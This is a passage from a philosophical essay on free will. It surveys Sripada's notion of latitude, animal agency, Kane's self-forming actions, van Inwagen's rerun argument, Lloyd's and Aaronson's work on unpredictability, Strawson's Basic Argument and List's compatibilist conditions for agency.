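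His main example is a student planning her spring break. She could go to a beach with friends, visit her family or stay on campus to catch up on biochemistry. She would rather paint, which leads her to wonder whether she wants to be a doctor at all, and how she would fit in the shifts she needs to pay her fees.

Sripada lists five things that make this possible. People can build large plans out of smaller ones, think decades ahead, and treat their own desires as things to encourage or resist, so that "stop wanting to be a doctor" becomes an option too. They are also creative, and they have technology that gives them more things to do.

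Simple arithmetic shows how quickly options multiply. If a plan has ten steps and each step offers three choices, the number of possible plans is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

If an animal has three choices at each step, looking one step ahead gives it three options. Each extra step triples the total, so a twenty-step plan can take about 3.5 billion forms. A fairly small improvement in planning can therefore enormously increase the number of options.

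Nobody considers 59,049 plans, which would take more than sixteen hours at one per second. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, describes deliberation as a search in which people bring possibilities to mind one at a time. Someone making coffee who discovers that there is no milk keeps the aim of having coffee in mind while she looks for ways round the problem, such as going to the shop or drinking it black. When the obvious ideas fail, she can widen the search to less obvious ones. So if numbers like 59,049 matter to freedom, it must be because people can reach so many plans by searching, without having them all in view.

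Sripada thinks an extra option makes someone freer only if it expresses something the person cares about. Being able to wiggle one's little finger once, twice or three times adds options but no freedom worth having. He also gives more weight to options that express different cares. To measure this, he imagines a space with one dimension for each of a person's cares. An option's position depends on how far it serves or harms each care.

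A patient choosing between two equally good cancer treatments with similar side effects has very similar options. Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. His options were very different because each would have served something he cared about deeply at the expense of something else. Sripada thinks the young man had more "latitude" than the patient, his term for the room for self-expression that a person's options provide.

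Latitude, the range of options a person can imagine, does not by itself make a choice free. An addicted novelist may imagine a hundred ways to spend the afternoon and still be unable to do anything except take the drug. Sripada accepts this and treats the ability to select among options as a further necessary condition. But he insists that choosing better makes someone more rational, not freer. He thinks a creature that has a wide range of options and sometimes picks badly is freer than one that always picks the best of a few simple options.

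That seems right if the second creature's mistakes are occasional. But if it keeps choosing the immediate option because it cannot give proper weight to the future, its long-term plans will make little difference to what it does. Options seem to increase freedom only if one can act on them.

Latitude also seems to explain some kinds of unfreedom better than others. A woman with a violent husband may never have thought of leaving as something a wife could do. She could give her reasons for staying, and she might respond well to reasons within the life she knows, but she lacks the option of leaving. The same may be true of people in a cult, and Sripada mentions ideologies that narrow what people take to be possible. In these cases, one new idea can make someone much freer. But a man who has thought of ten suitable jobs gains little control over his choice by thinking of an eleventh. If options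 matter mainly because they let people consider real alternatives to what they are doing, there is no reason to expect freedom to keep growing with the number of options.

Some of Sripada's conclusions are also hard to accept. He says that a yogi who cared only about meditation would have very little freedom, because only one option could ever express what he cares about. Perhaps that is true of someone who doesn't care even about food or staying alive. But the theory also implies that anyone whose interests narrow over time loses some freedom, even if she thought carefully about what to give up. And if technology increases latitude, people with smartphones have more free will than their grandparents had, other things being equal. It seems more natural to say that they have more opportunities.

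### Animals that plan and explore

People and animals differ greatly in how they construct options, but the difference is one of degree, as Sripada himself says. Hills describes recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that keeps track of places. Before an animal decides where to go, cells there can replay patterns of activity from its earlier experiences. The rat in the maze may therefore be doing something like imagining the two arms. Animals can also learn to be inventive. Karen Pryor and colleagues rewarded porpoises only for doing things they had never done before, and the porpoises learned to produce new behaviour on cue. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would choose and keep a tool they could not use until 17 hours later.

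The philosopher Helen Steward goes further and thinks many animals have the power to act or not to act. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, she uses a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because it must dissolve in the right conditions. A woman has a two-way power to raise her arm, because she can raise it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aristotle thought only rational agents have this second kind of power. In Steward's view, instinct gives a dog its general aims, but the dog settles whether to urinate now or chase a stick.

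Her most striking example is a jumping spider called *Portia*, which hunts other spiders. Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one try and fail to lure another spider from the centre of its web. *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, then reappeared on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and ate the other spider.

Steward argues that animal agency is the foundation of free will and already conflicts with determinism, though she does not claim that animals have "full-blown" free will, which she associates with choosing one's values and the kind of life one wants to lead. In her *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2014), she argues that a brick breaks a window only because someone threw it, whereas an animal is the real source of its movements. Earlier events influence what an animal does but cannot completely settle it, or they would be the real source instead. She requires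 only that the particular action might not have happened, not that the agent could have made the opposite choice for the same reasons.

*Portia*'s hunt is good evidence that a spider can plan a route and keep to it while its prey is out of sight. It is much weaker evidence of a two-way power, because we cannot return the spider to exactly the same situation and see whether it acts differently. A compatibilist could accept all of Wilcox and Jackson's observations and explain them by the spider's sensitivity to its surroundings.

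Steward's kind of agency also does not distinguish free choices from unfree ones. It includes habitual and unthinking actions, such as fidgeting. Even Frankfurt's unwilling addict is an agent in her sense, since he decides where to go for the drug and whom to ask. If she is right, free will needs a two-way power, but the addict has that power and still lacks something else that free will needs.

### Spontaneous behaviour in flies

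In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2010) argues that evolution favours animals that are hard to predict. A fish that senses a sudden pressure change on one side turns away from it. The tentacled snake exploits this by disturbing the water with the rear of its body, so that the fish turns into its mouth. Cockroaches run from a puff of air, but their direction varies so much that a predator cannot know where to wait.

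Such variation could be noise, or a response to stimuli that researchers have missed. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tested this by tethering fruit flies inside a plain white drum and measuring their attempts to turn. The flies kept trying to turn even though nothing they could see changed. They had more long intervals between turns than simple random processes would produce, and the order of the intervals mattered, because shuffling them removed the pattern. The researchers concluded that the flies' brains generate the turns and that random noise is not enough to explain them. They add that the process in the brain may be deterministic.

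Flies also behave differently from one another in the same situation. Brembs quotes the geneticist Seymour Benzer, who put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Most ran to the light, but some did not. When Benzer retested the two groups separately, about the same proportion of each ran to the light, so the flies did not fall into two fixed types. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, report that about 70 per cent of flies chose the bright arm of a maze and 30 per cent the dark arm. They conclude that both individual character and spontaneity contribute to these choices.

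Brembs infers that free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees, and that it does not require consciousness. He regards variable behaviour as necessary for free will but not sufficient, since nobody would hold a person responsible for harm caused by convulsions during an epileptic seizure.

Involuntary tics are a similar case, because their timing is hard to predict but people do not choose them. Skill raises a different problem, because a professional golfer has more control over her swing than a beginner does, yet her swing varies less. Brembs can answer that brains regulate how much behaviour varies. In one experiment he describes, a heat beam came on whenever a tethered fly turned left, and flies learned to turn left less often. The golfer can likewise play the same shot every time or try something new. This answer is reasonable, but it means control explains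 her freedom better than variability does.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

The candidates differ most over people who cannot reason or plan as ordinary adults do. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies of two or three months soon kicked more. Steward could say that such a baby settles whether to kick, and Hobbes would say she has liberty if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Bramhall would say she acts voluntarily but not yet freely. Fischer and Ravizza would not hold her responsible, because she recognises no moral reasons and does not see herself as an agent. In Sripada's terms, she has very little latitude.

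Aquinas argues that free will is a power, and that if it were an act it would not always remain in a person. Someone who is asleep still has free will, although she is not using it. He could say the same of a baby, who cannot yet reason but belongs to a kind of being that does. But this doesn't make any of the baby's present choices free. A sleeping pianist already knows how to play the piano, while a baby does not, even if she will one day learn.

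Severe cognitive disability can be permanent, so we cannot always say that the person will acquire the missing capacity later. A woman with such a disability might not speak or be able to plan her day, but still push away one food, reach for another, and calm down when a particular carer arrives. She responds to some reasons and has some options that express what she cares about. On most of these accounts, she has some of what makes choice free, at least about food and company, though she is not a fitting target of blame. Bramhall, who requires deliberation, would probably disagree. The answer does not settle how others should treat her, because pain is as bad for her as for anyone else and what she wants still matters.

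Autism shows why measuring free will by options or variability is risky. Sripada suggests that some people with autistic traits construct fewer options because they find it harder to imagine the future. Brembs mentions autism and depression as conditions that make behaviour less variable. Taken at face value, both accounts imply that some autistic people have less free will than most others. But an autistic man may eat the same lunch every day because he likes it and enjoys the routine. If he could change it when he had a good reason to, he chooses his lunch as freely as a colleague who tries somewhere new each week. Reasons-responsiveness is a better measure here because it depends on what he would do if his reasons changed.

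### Whether a difference of degree is enough

Even if people and animals differ only in degree, that difference could explain why people have free will and animals do not, because differences of degree can be very important. Some people are clearly bald, although no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. The arithmetic of plans also shows that one more step of foresight can multiply what an agent could do. But it does not show at what point an agent becomes free, since nothing special happens when the number of plans passes a thousand.

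The degrees also don't all fall on one scale. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that agents can have to varying degrees, including representing their surroundings, setting goals, planning and learning from mistakes. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds somewhere to settle on a reef has some of these capacities but cannot plan, and much the same is true of a robotic vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton recommend giving each agent a profile instead of a rank. A raven might plan further ahead than a two-year-old child but use language far less well, so there may be no single answer to which is freer.

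In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats a person as able to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate what they decide. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to choose where to live but not how to invest an inheritance. The Act sets a threshold because doctors and courts need a yes or no, without implying that everyone above it has the same abilities.

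Free will could come in degrees. How much a choice is up to someone would depend on how well she can recognise reasons, think of real alternatives and act on her conclusion in that situation. Blame could then vary with her degree of control, just as people already blame a ten-year-old less than an adult for the same theft.

This approach does not separate all humans from all other animals, because some animals can do more of what these theories describe than human infants and some adults with severe disabilities can. Anyone who thinks that all humans have free will and no animals do must therefore base that view on something other than individual ability. Aquinas could appeal to the kind of being someone is, but that does not explain how a person who cannot reason controls what she does. The alternative is to accept that some animals' choices are partly up to them, and that humans differ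 in how much control they have.

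## Undetermined, unpredictable and self-made choice

If determinism is true, a woman may recognise good reasons, think of real alternatives and act on her conclusion, but the past and the laws of nature fixed that conclusion before she was born. Libertarians think that her choice is then not really up to her. They hold that freedom depends partly on how a choice comes about, so a choice that comes about in the wrong way is not free, however well she reasons.

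The idea that some events have no determining cause is very old. Epicurus taught that atoms occasionally swerve from their usual paths. Many readers think he hoped the swerves would make room for free will, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is controversial and that nobody knows how he thought they would help.

Quantum mechanics revived the idea. In 1928 the physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that science no longer had a moral objection to free will, and Arthur Compton later proposed that the brain might amplify tiny quantum events until they affected decisions. Lloyd (2013) reports in *A Turing test for free will* that both men backtracked, because randomness seems to make choice no freer than determinism does. For example, when people toss a coin because they can't decide, the result of the toss determines what they do.

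### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane tried to show that an undetermined choice can still belong to the person who makes it. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he allows that character may determine most of what people do, as long as they formed that character partly through earlier undetermined choices, which he calls "self-forming actions".

Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to a meeting that matters for her career. She sees someone being attacked in an alley and has to decide whether to stop and get help. His account of what happens next goes roughly like this:

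1. She has strong reasons both to stop and to go on, and she makes an effort to do each.
2. The conflict makes her brain so sensitive that tiny undetermined events affect which effort succeeds.
3. Whichever succeeds, she does something that she was trying to do, for reasons of her own.
4. So she is responsible for the choice, and also for the small change it makes to her character.

If she stops, she may find it easier to stop next time. Years later she might help a stranger without hesitating, and Kane would say this too is ultimately up to her, because she helped make herself someone who does such things. Unlike the wrist movements in Libet's experiment, the choice in the alley matters to her.

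### Rerunning the same moment

Peter van Inwagen is a libertarian, but he gave one of the best-known arguments that undetermined choices are a matter of luck. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), he imagines Alice making an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets events run forward again, repeating this a thousand times.

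Alice will sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth. If the chances are even, she will probably tell the truth in about 500 of the 1,000 reruns, with a 95 per cent chance that the total will fall between about 470 and 530. Van Inwagen asks what someone who had watched 726 reruns would think about the next one. Alice will start it with the same character, reasons and thoughts as before, so it seems to be pure chance whether she lies. But the original choice was no different from the reruns, so it seems to have been chance too.

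Kane replies that people can be responsible for something even if chance could have prevented it. Suppose a man tries to smash a glass table with his fist, and undetermined events in his nerves might weaken the blow. If the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it might not have broken. Kane thinks that chance likewise makes each of the businesswoman's efforts harder, but that if an effort succeeds, the success is still her own doing.

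This is a good answer for the man, who was trying to do only one thing, but the businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things. Her effort to help explains why she helped, but she would have made the same effort in a rerun in which she hurried on to her meeting. Nothing about her explains why one effort succeeded and the other failed. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, raises this objection by asking why a person whose character is improved by such efforts is not "merely lucky".

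Kane can fairly say that an agent whose choice is undetermined has as much control as she would have had if it had been determined. Either way, she acts for her own reasons and does something she was trying to do. But his theory was supposed to give her more than that. Indeterminism gives her an open future, which some people value for its own sake, but it is hard to see how it gives her more control over which future she gets.

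Strawson also argues that observation could never show determinism to be false. If responsibility depends on indeterminism, we could therefore never know whether anyone is responsible. Kane's account also requires the indeterminism to affect the brain at the moment of a difficult choice.

### Whether the agent can settle the matter

Some libertarians think events cannot supply the missing control. They share Reid's view that the person, not her motives, causes a free choice. Roderick Chisholm revived this view in the 1960s, and Timothy O'Connor developed it in *Persons and Causes* (2000). On O'Connor's account, Alice's reasons make some choices more likely than others, but Alice herself brings about the decision.

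Supporters of agent causation can therefore deny that the reruns are a matter of chance. An outcome is a matter of chance when nothing settles it, and Alice settles it in every rerun. The variation shows only that she has what Steward calls a two-way power. Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013), also questions whether the results would converge on a fixed proportion. If free choices have no definite probabilities, the proportion might never stabilise, and the comparison with a coin toss would be less convincing.

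Van Inwagen thinks agent causation does not help. In some reruns Alice causes a decision to lie, in others she causes a decision to tell the truth, and nothing about her beforehand explains the difference. O'Connor could answer that a reason can explain a choice without making it inevitable. If Alice tells the truth because she promised to, the promise explains her choice. That seems right, but loyalty to a friend would have explained a lie equally well, so we still would not know why the promise mattered more to her than the friend did.

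In 1934, the philosopher C. D. Broad raised a problem about timing. Alice exists all morning, but she decides at noon. If some change in her caused the decision, we can explain why it happened then, but its cause was an event. If Alice caused it without any change in her causing it, it is unclear why she didn't cause it at eleven. An agent-causal theorist might say that Alice's reasons gave her the opportunity at noon and she took it. But this comes close to saying that she is free because she has the power to choose freely, which fails the test of describing the capacity without using "free" or an equivalent.

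### Hodgson's conscious grasp of wholes

David Hodgson, an Australian judge who also wrote philosophy, thought that Kane had not explained how people make a difficult choice without making it arbitrarily. His own explanation relies on consciousness. Hodgson (2008), in *A Role for Consciousness*, proposes that consciousness lets an organism respond to a situation as a whole, in addition to its separate features. His argument is roughly this:

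1. Laws of nature and computer programs apply to a situation only through features that other situations can share, such as its type or a measurable quantity.
2. A conscious experience combines many features, and the combination may be unique.
3. So no law or rule applies to the combination as a whole.
4. People can still respond to it, and often respond well.
5. So some of their choices are neither determined nor random.

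Hodgson's example is George Gershwin composing "The Man I Love". Unconscious processes presumably suggested ways for the tune to continue, but Gershwin had to hear how each one sounded before he could accept or reject it. A computer could identify the finished melody from its notes, but Hodgson thinks no existing rule could have determined whether the whole melody sounded right. He thinks something similar happens when people compare hunger with a promise, since the two have no common scale.

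If Hodgson is right, a zombie twin of the woman who stayed with her father would not always choose as she did, because the twin could follow rules but could not respond to the situation as she experienced it.

It is doubtful that the uniqueness of experiences leaves a gap in the laws. Capes (2012), reviewing Hodgson's book *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will*, asks why general laws could not apply to unique experiences, and why there could not be deterministic laws about qualities as well as quantities. Every snowflake may be unique, but they all melt according to the same physics, which applies to their parts and how those parts fit together. Hodgson needs to show that an experience has effects that general laws about its parts and their arrangement could not explain.

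His contrast with computers is also less convincing now. He thought that a program could not capture the informal reasoning people use when the evidence is inconclusive. Language models now do a lot of this reasoning by calculation, including about situations that nobody has described before. People may reason differently, but reasoning about a new situation from inconclusive evidence does not by itself require a mind that is not bound by rules.

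Clark (2005), in *Hodgson's Black Box*, objects that Hodgson never explains what makes the final selection. In the paper Clark discusses, Hodgson says that everyone has the same capacity to select, and that people act differently because they have different characters. But if the capacity is the same in everyone, it cannot explain why one person helps a stranger and another walks past. Clark concludes that if a person's reasons and character do not settle the choice either, there is no reason why she made it. Hodgson admits that he cannot explain how people respond to whole experiences in a way that no rule determines. He thinks they must do so, because otherwise consciousness would have given our ancestors no advantage and would not have evolved. Clark replies that feeling pain may be what certain useful brain processes are like for the person who has them, in which case evolution could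 favour the feeling and the processes together.

Hodgson's proposal would need evidence that undetermined events in the brain affect people's decisions, and that conscious experience affects how those events turn out. The second is much harder to get, because quantum mechanics already gives the probability of each outcome. If the outcomes match these probabilities, randomness explains them just as well as consciousness does. Strong evidence for Hodgson would be outcomes that depart from the probabilities in favour of better choices, but only when the person is conscious of the relevant facts. This would also mean that quantum mechanics gives the wrong probabilities for brains. Clark reports that Hodgson expected people's selections to come close to the quantum statistics, so an experiment would have little to detect.

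Researchers could more easily test whether people handle new situations better when they are conscious of them. But global workspace theory also predicts that they do, and it doesn't require any gap in physical law.

### Why nobody can always predict a decision

Lloyd argues that people feel free because they cannot generally know what they will decide until they have decided, and that this would be so even if determinism were true. His proof is about "deciders", meaning anything that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no questions and reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate.

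The first part adapts a proof by Alan Turing. Suppose someone builds a perfect predictor that can foresee how any decider will answer any question, or whether it will never answer. We could then build a contrary decider that consults the predictor about its own answer, then answers no if the prediction is "yes" and yes if the prediction is anything else. The predictor is wrong about this decider, so it isn't perfect.

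Turing's proof allows unlimited time, whereas real decisions have deadlines. As Lloyd points out, a dog that takes too long to decide whether to run away will have to fight. He therefore gives a second proof for deciders that must finish within a set number of steps, with silence counting as "no". It uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

1. List all the deciders that work within the limit, and number the questions. Put their answers in a grid, with a row for each decider and a column for each question.
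2. Suppose there is a general method that can work out any answer in the grid within the same limit.
3. Use it to build a new decider that answers question 1 the opposite way to decider 1, question 2 the opposite way to decider 2, and so on.
4. The new decider also works within the limit, so it must already be somewhere on the list. Say it is decider 50.
5. It must answer question 50 the opposite way to decider 50. But it *is* decider 50, so it would have to contradict its own answer.
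6. This is impossible, so there is no such method. Any general way of predicting deciders must sometimes take more steps than the limit allows them.

The start of the grid might look like this. The new decider reverses the answers in bold, so it differs from every row above it in at least one place.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
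| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| New decider | No | Yes | No |

Lloyd concludes that it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself. But his proof rules out only a method that works for every decider and every question, so particular decisions may still be easy to predict. He says that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that he might order anything, while his wife knew that he would have the half plate of chile rellenos. The proof is also about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a computer much faster than the brain could go through the same steps and finish first.

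The proof does help explain why deliberation would still have a point if determinism were true. Someone who wants to know what she will decide cannot rely on a shortcut, so she usually has to think it through. Searle's diner is in this position when he tries to wait and see what he will order.

Lloyd also proposes a test that deciders give themselves. They ask whether they make decisions, whether they do so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether they can model their own behaviour and that of others, and whether they can predict their own decisions. Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass, and that it would not have to be conscious to do so.

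However, the test is about *believing* that one is free. A man with a severe addiction may not know whether he will get through the evening without taking the drug. He makes decisions, reasons about them, thinks about his own behaviour and cannot predict it, so he passes, but his uncertainty gives him no more control over the craving.

### Unknown odds and perfect copies

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) uses the term "Knightian freedom" for unpredictability that even an unlimited computer could not overcome. The term refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty about the odds themselves. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay in the next hour. An agent with Knightian freedom would be harder to predict than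 the atom, because nobody could reliably calculate even the probabilities.

Aaronson suggests how this might be physically possible. Some quantum states may have survived from the early universe without leaving any record that would reveal what they are. If such states affect molecules in the brain and thereby influence people's decisions, no amount of computing power would be enough to predict those decisions. No one could make a perfect copy of the brain either, because quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown quantum state to be copied exactly. Whether brains depend on such states is an unanswered empirical question.

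Aaronson thinks that perfect copying would threaten freedom. Suppose a machine scans the woman with the sick father on Monday, runs a copy of her mind, and seals its prediction in an envelope. On Friday, after days of worry, she turns down the job, opens the envelope, and finds that the machine predicted her choice. If such predictions were always right, she might well wonder whether she had decided anything, and whether she was the original or a copy. Aaronson distinguishes weak compatibilists, who think that free will could survive determinism, from strong ones, who think that it could also survive a machine that actually made these predictions. His worry is compatible with the weak view but not with the strong one.

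The envelope may be disturbing, but it does not obviously take away any of her control. The prediction was right because the copy considered the same reasons she did. If her father had recovered over the weekend, and the machine had been given this information, both she and the copy would have taken the job. Her decision depended on what she cared about, whether or not someone else knew the result.

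Copying becomes more dangerous if other people can use the copy against her. An employer could test ten thousand arguments on it and then use the one that always makes her sign, much as the tentacled snake exploits the fish's escape reflex. This would be impossible if nobody could copy her, so unpredictability would protect her control from other people, but she would need to have that control already.

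Knightian uncertainty cannot make a choice a person's own. If an ancient quantum state tips her decision, the decision seems no more hers than if the swerve of an atom had tipped it. Aaronson considers the unusual idea that her choice today helps to settle what the ancient state was, since nothing had recorded it before. Even if this makes sense, we would still have to explain what makes the choice hers.

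Aaronson treats unpredictability as necessary for free will, though he does not claim that the two are the same. But it may not even be necessary. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* gives the example of a toddler who answers "no" to everything. The answers are completely predictable, yet toddlers play this game to exercise their free will. Honest people also predictably return the extra money when a shopkeeper gives them too much change, and nobody thinks they would be freer if they sometimes kept it.

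### Strawson's Basic Argument

Galen Strawson thinks nobody can be truly responsible for their choices, whether those choices are determined, undetermined or unpredictable. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make sense of the claim that someone deserves eternal torment in hell or bliss in heaven. People can understand this idea without believing in either place, and Strawson thinks many atheists believe they have such responsibility.

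Strawson calls his case the Basic Argument. In a slightly shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in certain respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
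4. She could make that choice only if she already had some preferences, values or ideals to guide it.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must also be truly responsible for those earlier preferences, values or ideals, so she must have chosen them too.
6. That earlier choice would need still earlier principles, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

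The woman may have declined the job because she is loyal. Perhaps she used to be selfish and worked hard to change. But she must have had some reason to want to change, such as shame at having let a friend down, which other people might not have felt. If we keep going back, we reach a small child whose genes and upbringing were not up to her. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that the changes they attempt, and how far they succeed, depend on what they were already like. If chance plays a part as well, they are not responsible for that either.

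A similar problem arises for Aristotle, who said that a man is the father of his actions as he is of his children. He thought that people are responsible for their characters because they formed them through earlier choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems only to shift the problem to those earlier choices, which people's characters at the time also shaped. Kant held that people must have made themselves good or evil, or they could not be responsible for being so. Kane also accepts that people must be responsible for what they are like, and he thinks they can be, because nothing determined their self-forming actions. Strawson replies that people are not responsible for an outcome merely because nothing determined it.

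### Why more awareness does not help

Strawson knows his conclusion is hard to believe. He imagines someone going to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note. On the steps of the shop, a person is collecting money for Oxfam. The shopper stops, aware that she can buy the cake, give the money away or leave. It seems obvious to her that the choice is entirely up to her, and she may feel this just as strongly even if she believes in determinism or accepts the Basic Argument.

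In the later *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson thinks this awareness is not enough for true responsibility, although people naturally take it to be. When they can see their options so clearly, how they came to be the way they are hardly seems to matter. The woman is aware of her reasons for buying the cake and for giving the money away, but how much each reason moves her depends on what she is like, not on her awareness. She may also reflect on whether she is too selfish, but she did not ultimately choose her standards of selfishness or how much she minds failing to meet them.

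The same applies to Korsgaard's idea that people can step back from their impulses. Stepping back lets a person use more of her values to judge an impulse, so it may give her more control. But as Watson pointed out, she can reject some of her values only by relying on other values, and the regress applies to those too.

Adding a self that stands apart from character, or making that self more aware of itself, does not end the regress. Some people imagine that such a self considers the inclinations of character and then decides. Strawson replies that this self must also decide as it does either because of how it is or partly by chance. If it decides because of how it is, we can ask whether it made itself that way. If the decision is due to chance, the self is not responsible for the result.

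### Whether the demand is too strong

Compatibilists usually reject premise 2. They say a person can be responsible for what she does without being responsible for becoming the sort of person who does it. They think it is enough that she is a normal, self-aware adult acting without compulsion or, on Fischer and Ravizza's account, that she acts from a process of her own that responds to reasons.

Strawson accepts that people can be responsible in this sense, but he denies that this is what they have in mind when they think about blame and justice. He argues that if nobody makes themselves, punishing people for what they do is ultimately no fairer than punishing them for the colour of their hair, even if the punishment is useful or feels fitting.

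The comparison overlooks that a man who insults his colleagues can often stop if someone explains what he is doing to them, whereas hair cannot change colour in response to reasons. This gives us a reason to criticise his behaviour and not his hair, even though he created neither his character nor his hair colour. Strawson could answer that whether the man can respond to criticism is itself a matter of luck. That may be a good argument against making anyone suffer for ever, but it does not show that the man has no control over what he says tomorrow.

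Strawson says his idea of true responsibility is central to ordinary moral thought, but his own evidence is mixed. He describes people as feeling answerable for their characters, but also as feeling responsible for a choice regardless of how their characters were formed. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, and that this undermines the Basic Argument. If Hartman is right, Strawson cannot defend premise 2 simply by appealing to what most people believe.

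The compatibilist reply is most convincing if the question is what capacity makes some choices freer than others. Nobody creates themselves from nothing, so self-creation cannot distinguish a sleepwalker from someone who is awake, or an addict from someone who can stop. But people can shape themselves in more limited ways, like the driver who trained himself to squeeze the steering wheel whenever his phone vibrated. He did not choose to be someone who worries about accidents, but that worry led him to train himself, and he now has more control over his hands.

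## Free will as the best explanation of behaviour, in people and machines

The driver who trained himself to squeeze the steering wheel gained control over his hands without making an undetermined choice or creating himself. Some philosophers think free will never requires either. They hold that a person has free will if the best explanation of what she does is that she had options and chose between them, and that anything else whose behaviour is best explained the same way has free will too.

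Daniel Dennett inspired much of this approach. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he describes a human being as made entirely of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless "micro-robot". List infers that if people are free despite having only mindless parts, we cannot deny that a computer is free merely because its parts are mindless. This rebuts one objection to free will in machines but gives no reason to think that any machine has it.

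### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We could try to calculate when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts, which he called taking the "physical stance". It is much easier to take the "design stance", assume that the clock works as its makers intended, and check the setting. With people, we mostly take the "intentional stance". We work out what someone believes and wants, and expect her to do what makes sense given that. If a woman has promised to meet a friend at the station at six, we expect her to leave work in time, though nobody could predict this from her neurons.

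Dennett held that anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is an agent by definition. List thinks many people will object that this makes agency depend on the observer, so he treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

### List's three conditions

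List calls his three conditions for free will *intentional agency*, *alternative possibilities* and *causal control*. A being has causal control if its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He explains this with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Her intention makes the difference if both of these are true:

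1. If she did not have the intention, she would not raise her arm.
2. If she had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would raise her arm then too.

Her intention does better on this test than the exact state of her neurons. If a few neurons had fired slightly differently, she would probably still have intended to vote yes and her arm would still have gone up, so the exact neural state fails the first counterfactual, even though it produced the movement. List can accept that brain activity brings about everything she does and still say that her intention controls her actions.

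However, both counterfactuals can be true of someone who lacks control. Davidson's climber intends to let go of the rope, but the thought unnerves him and his hand slips. He would not have dropped the rope without that intention, and if the thought always unnerves him, he would also drop it in similar circumstances. He therefore passes the test even though he dropped the rope by accident.

List supports the condition of alternative possibilities by appealing to how we explain actions. A political scientist who explains someone's vote assumes that the voter could choose between several parties, compared them in light of her preferences, and picked one. If she had only one option, there would be no choice to explain. List concludes that anyone who accepts such explanations must accept that agents have options.

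### How options can be open if determinism is true

List argues that an agent can have more than one option even if determinism is true, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the agent. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee. Her brain could be in any of four microscopic states, and in all four she has the same tastes and knowledge and has not yet decided. Deterministic laws lead from two of these states to tea and from the other two to coffee. Only one drink is possible given her exact microscopic state, but both are possible given only her tastes, knowledge and indecision. List thinks free will requires options of this second kind.

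Many things are open in this way. A tossed coin may obey deterministic laws, but describing it only as "tossed" still leaves both heads and tails possible. List can answer that the coin fails his other conditions. But an incompatibilist, who thinks determinism rules out free will, will also point out that the woman is in one particular microscopic state. The past and the laws put her in that state, and only one drink can follow from it.

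The disagreement is about what "she could have had coffee" means. When we say that a chess player could have castled, we usually mean that the rules and the position allowed it, and we ignore the state of the atoms in her brain. List thinks we are right to ignore those details when we talk about agents. An incompatibilist can say that we ignore them only because we don't know them.

Some choices are predictable even at the level of agency, which raises a further difficulty for List. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he says he could choose otherwise. If a description of him as an agent includes his dislike, it may leave him no other possible choice. He therefore seems to count something as an option even when the agent's preferences rule it out. In List's view, Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could "do no other" than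 stand by his criticism of the Church, could likewise have taken it back, but only by abandoning his values. But if we ignore the agent's state of mind in this way, even Luke, the agoraphobic who cannot choose to go outside, seems to have the option of going out. List would have to explain why Luke's fear removes an option when Luther's values do not.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

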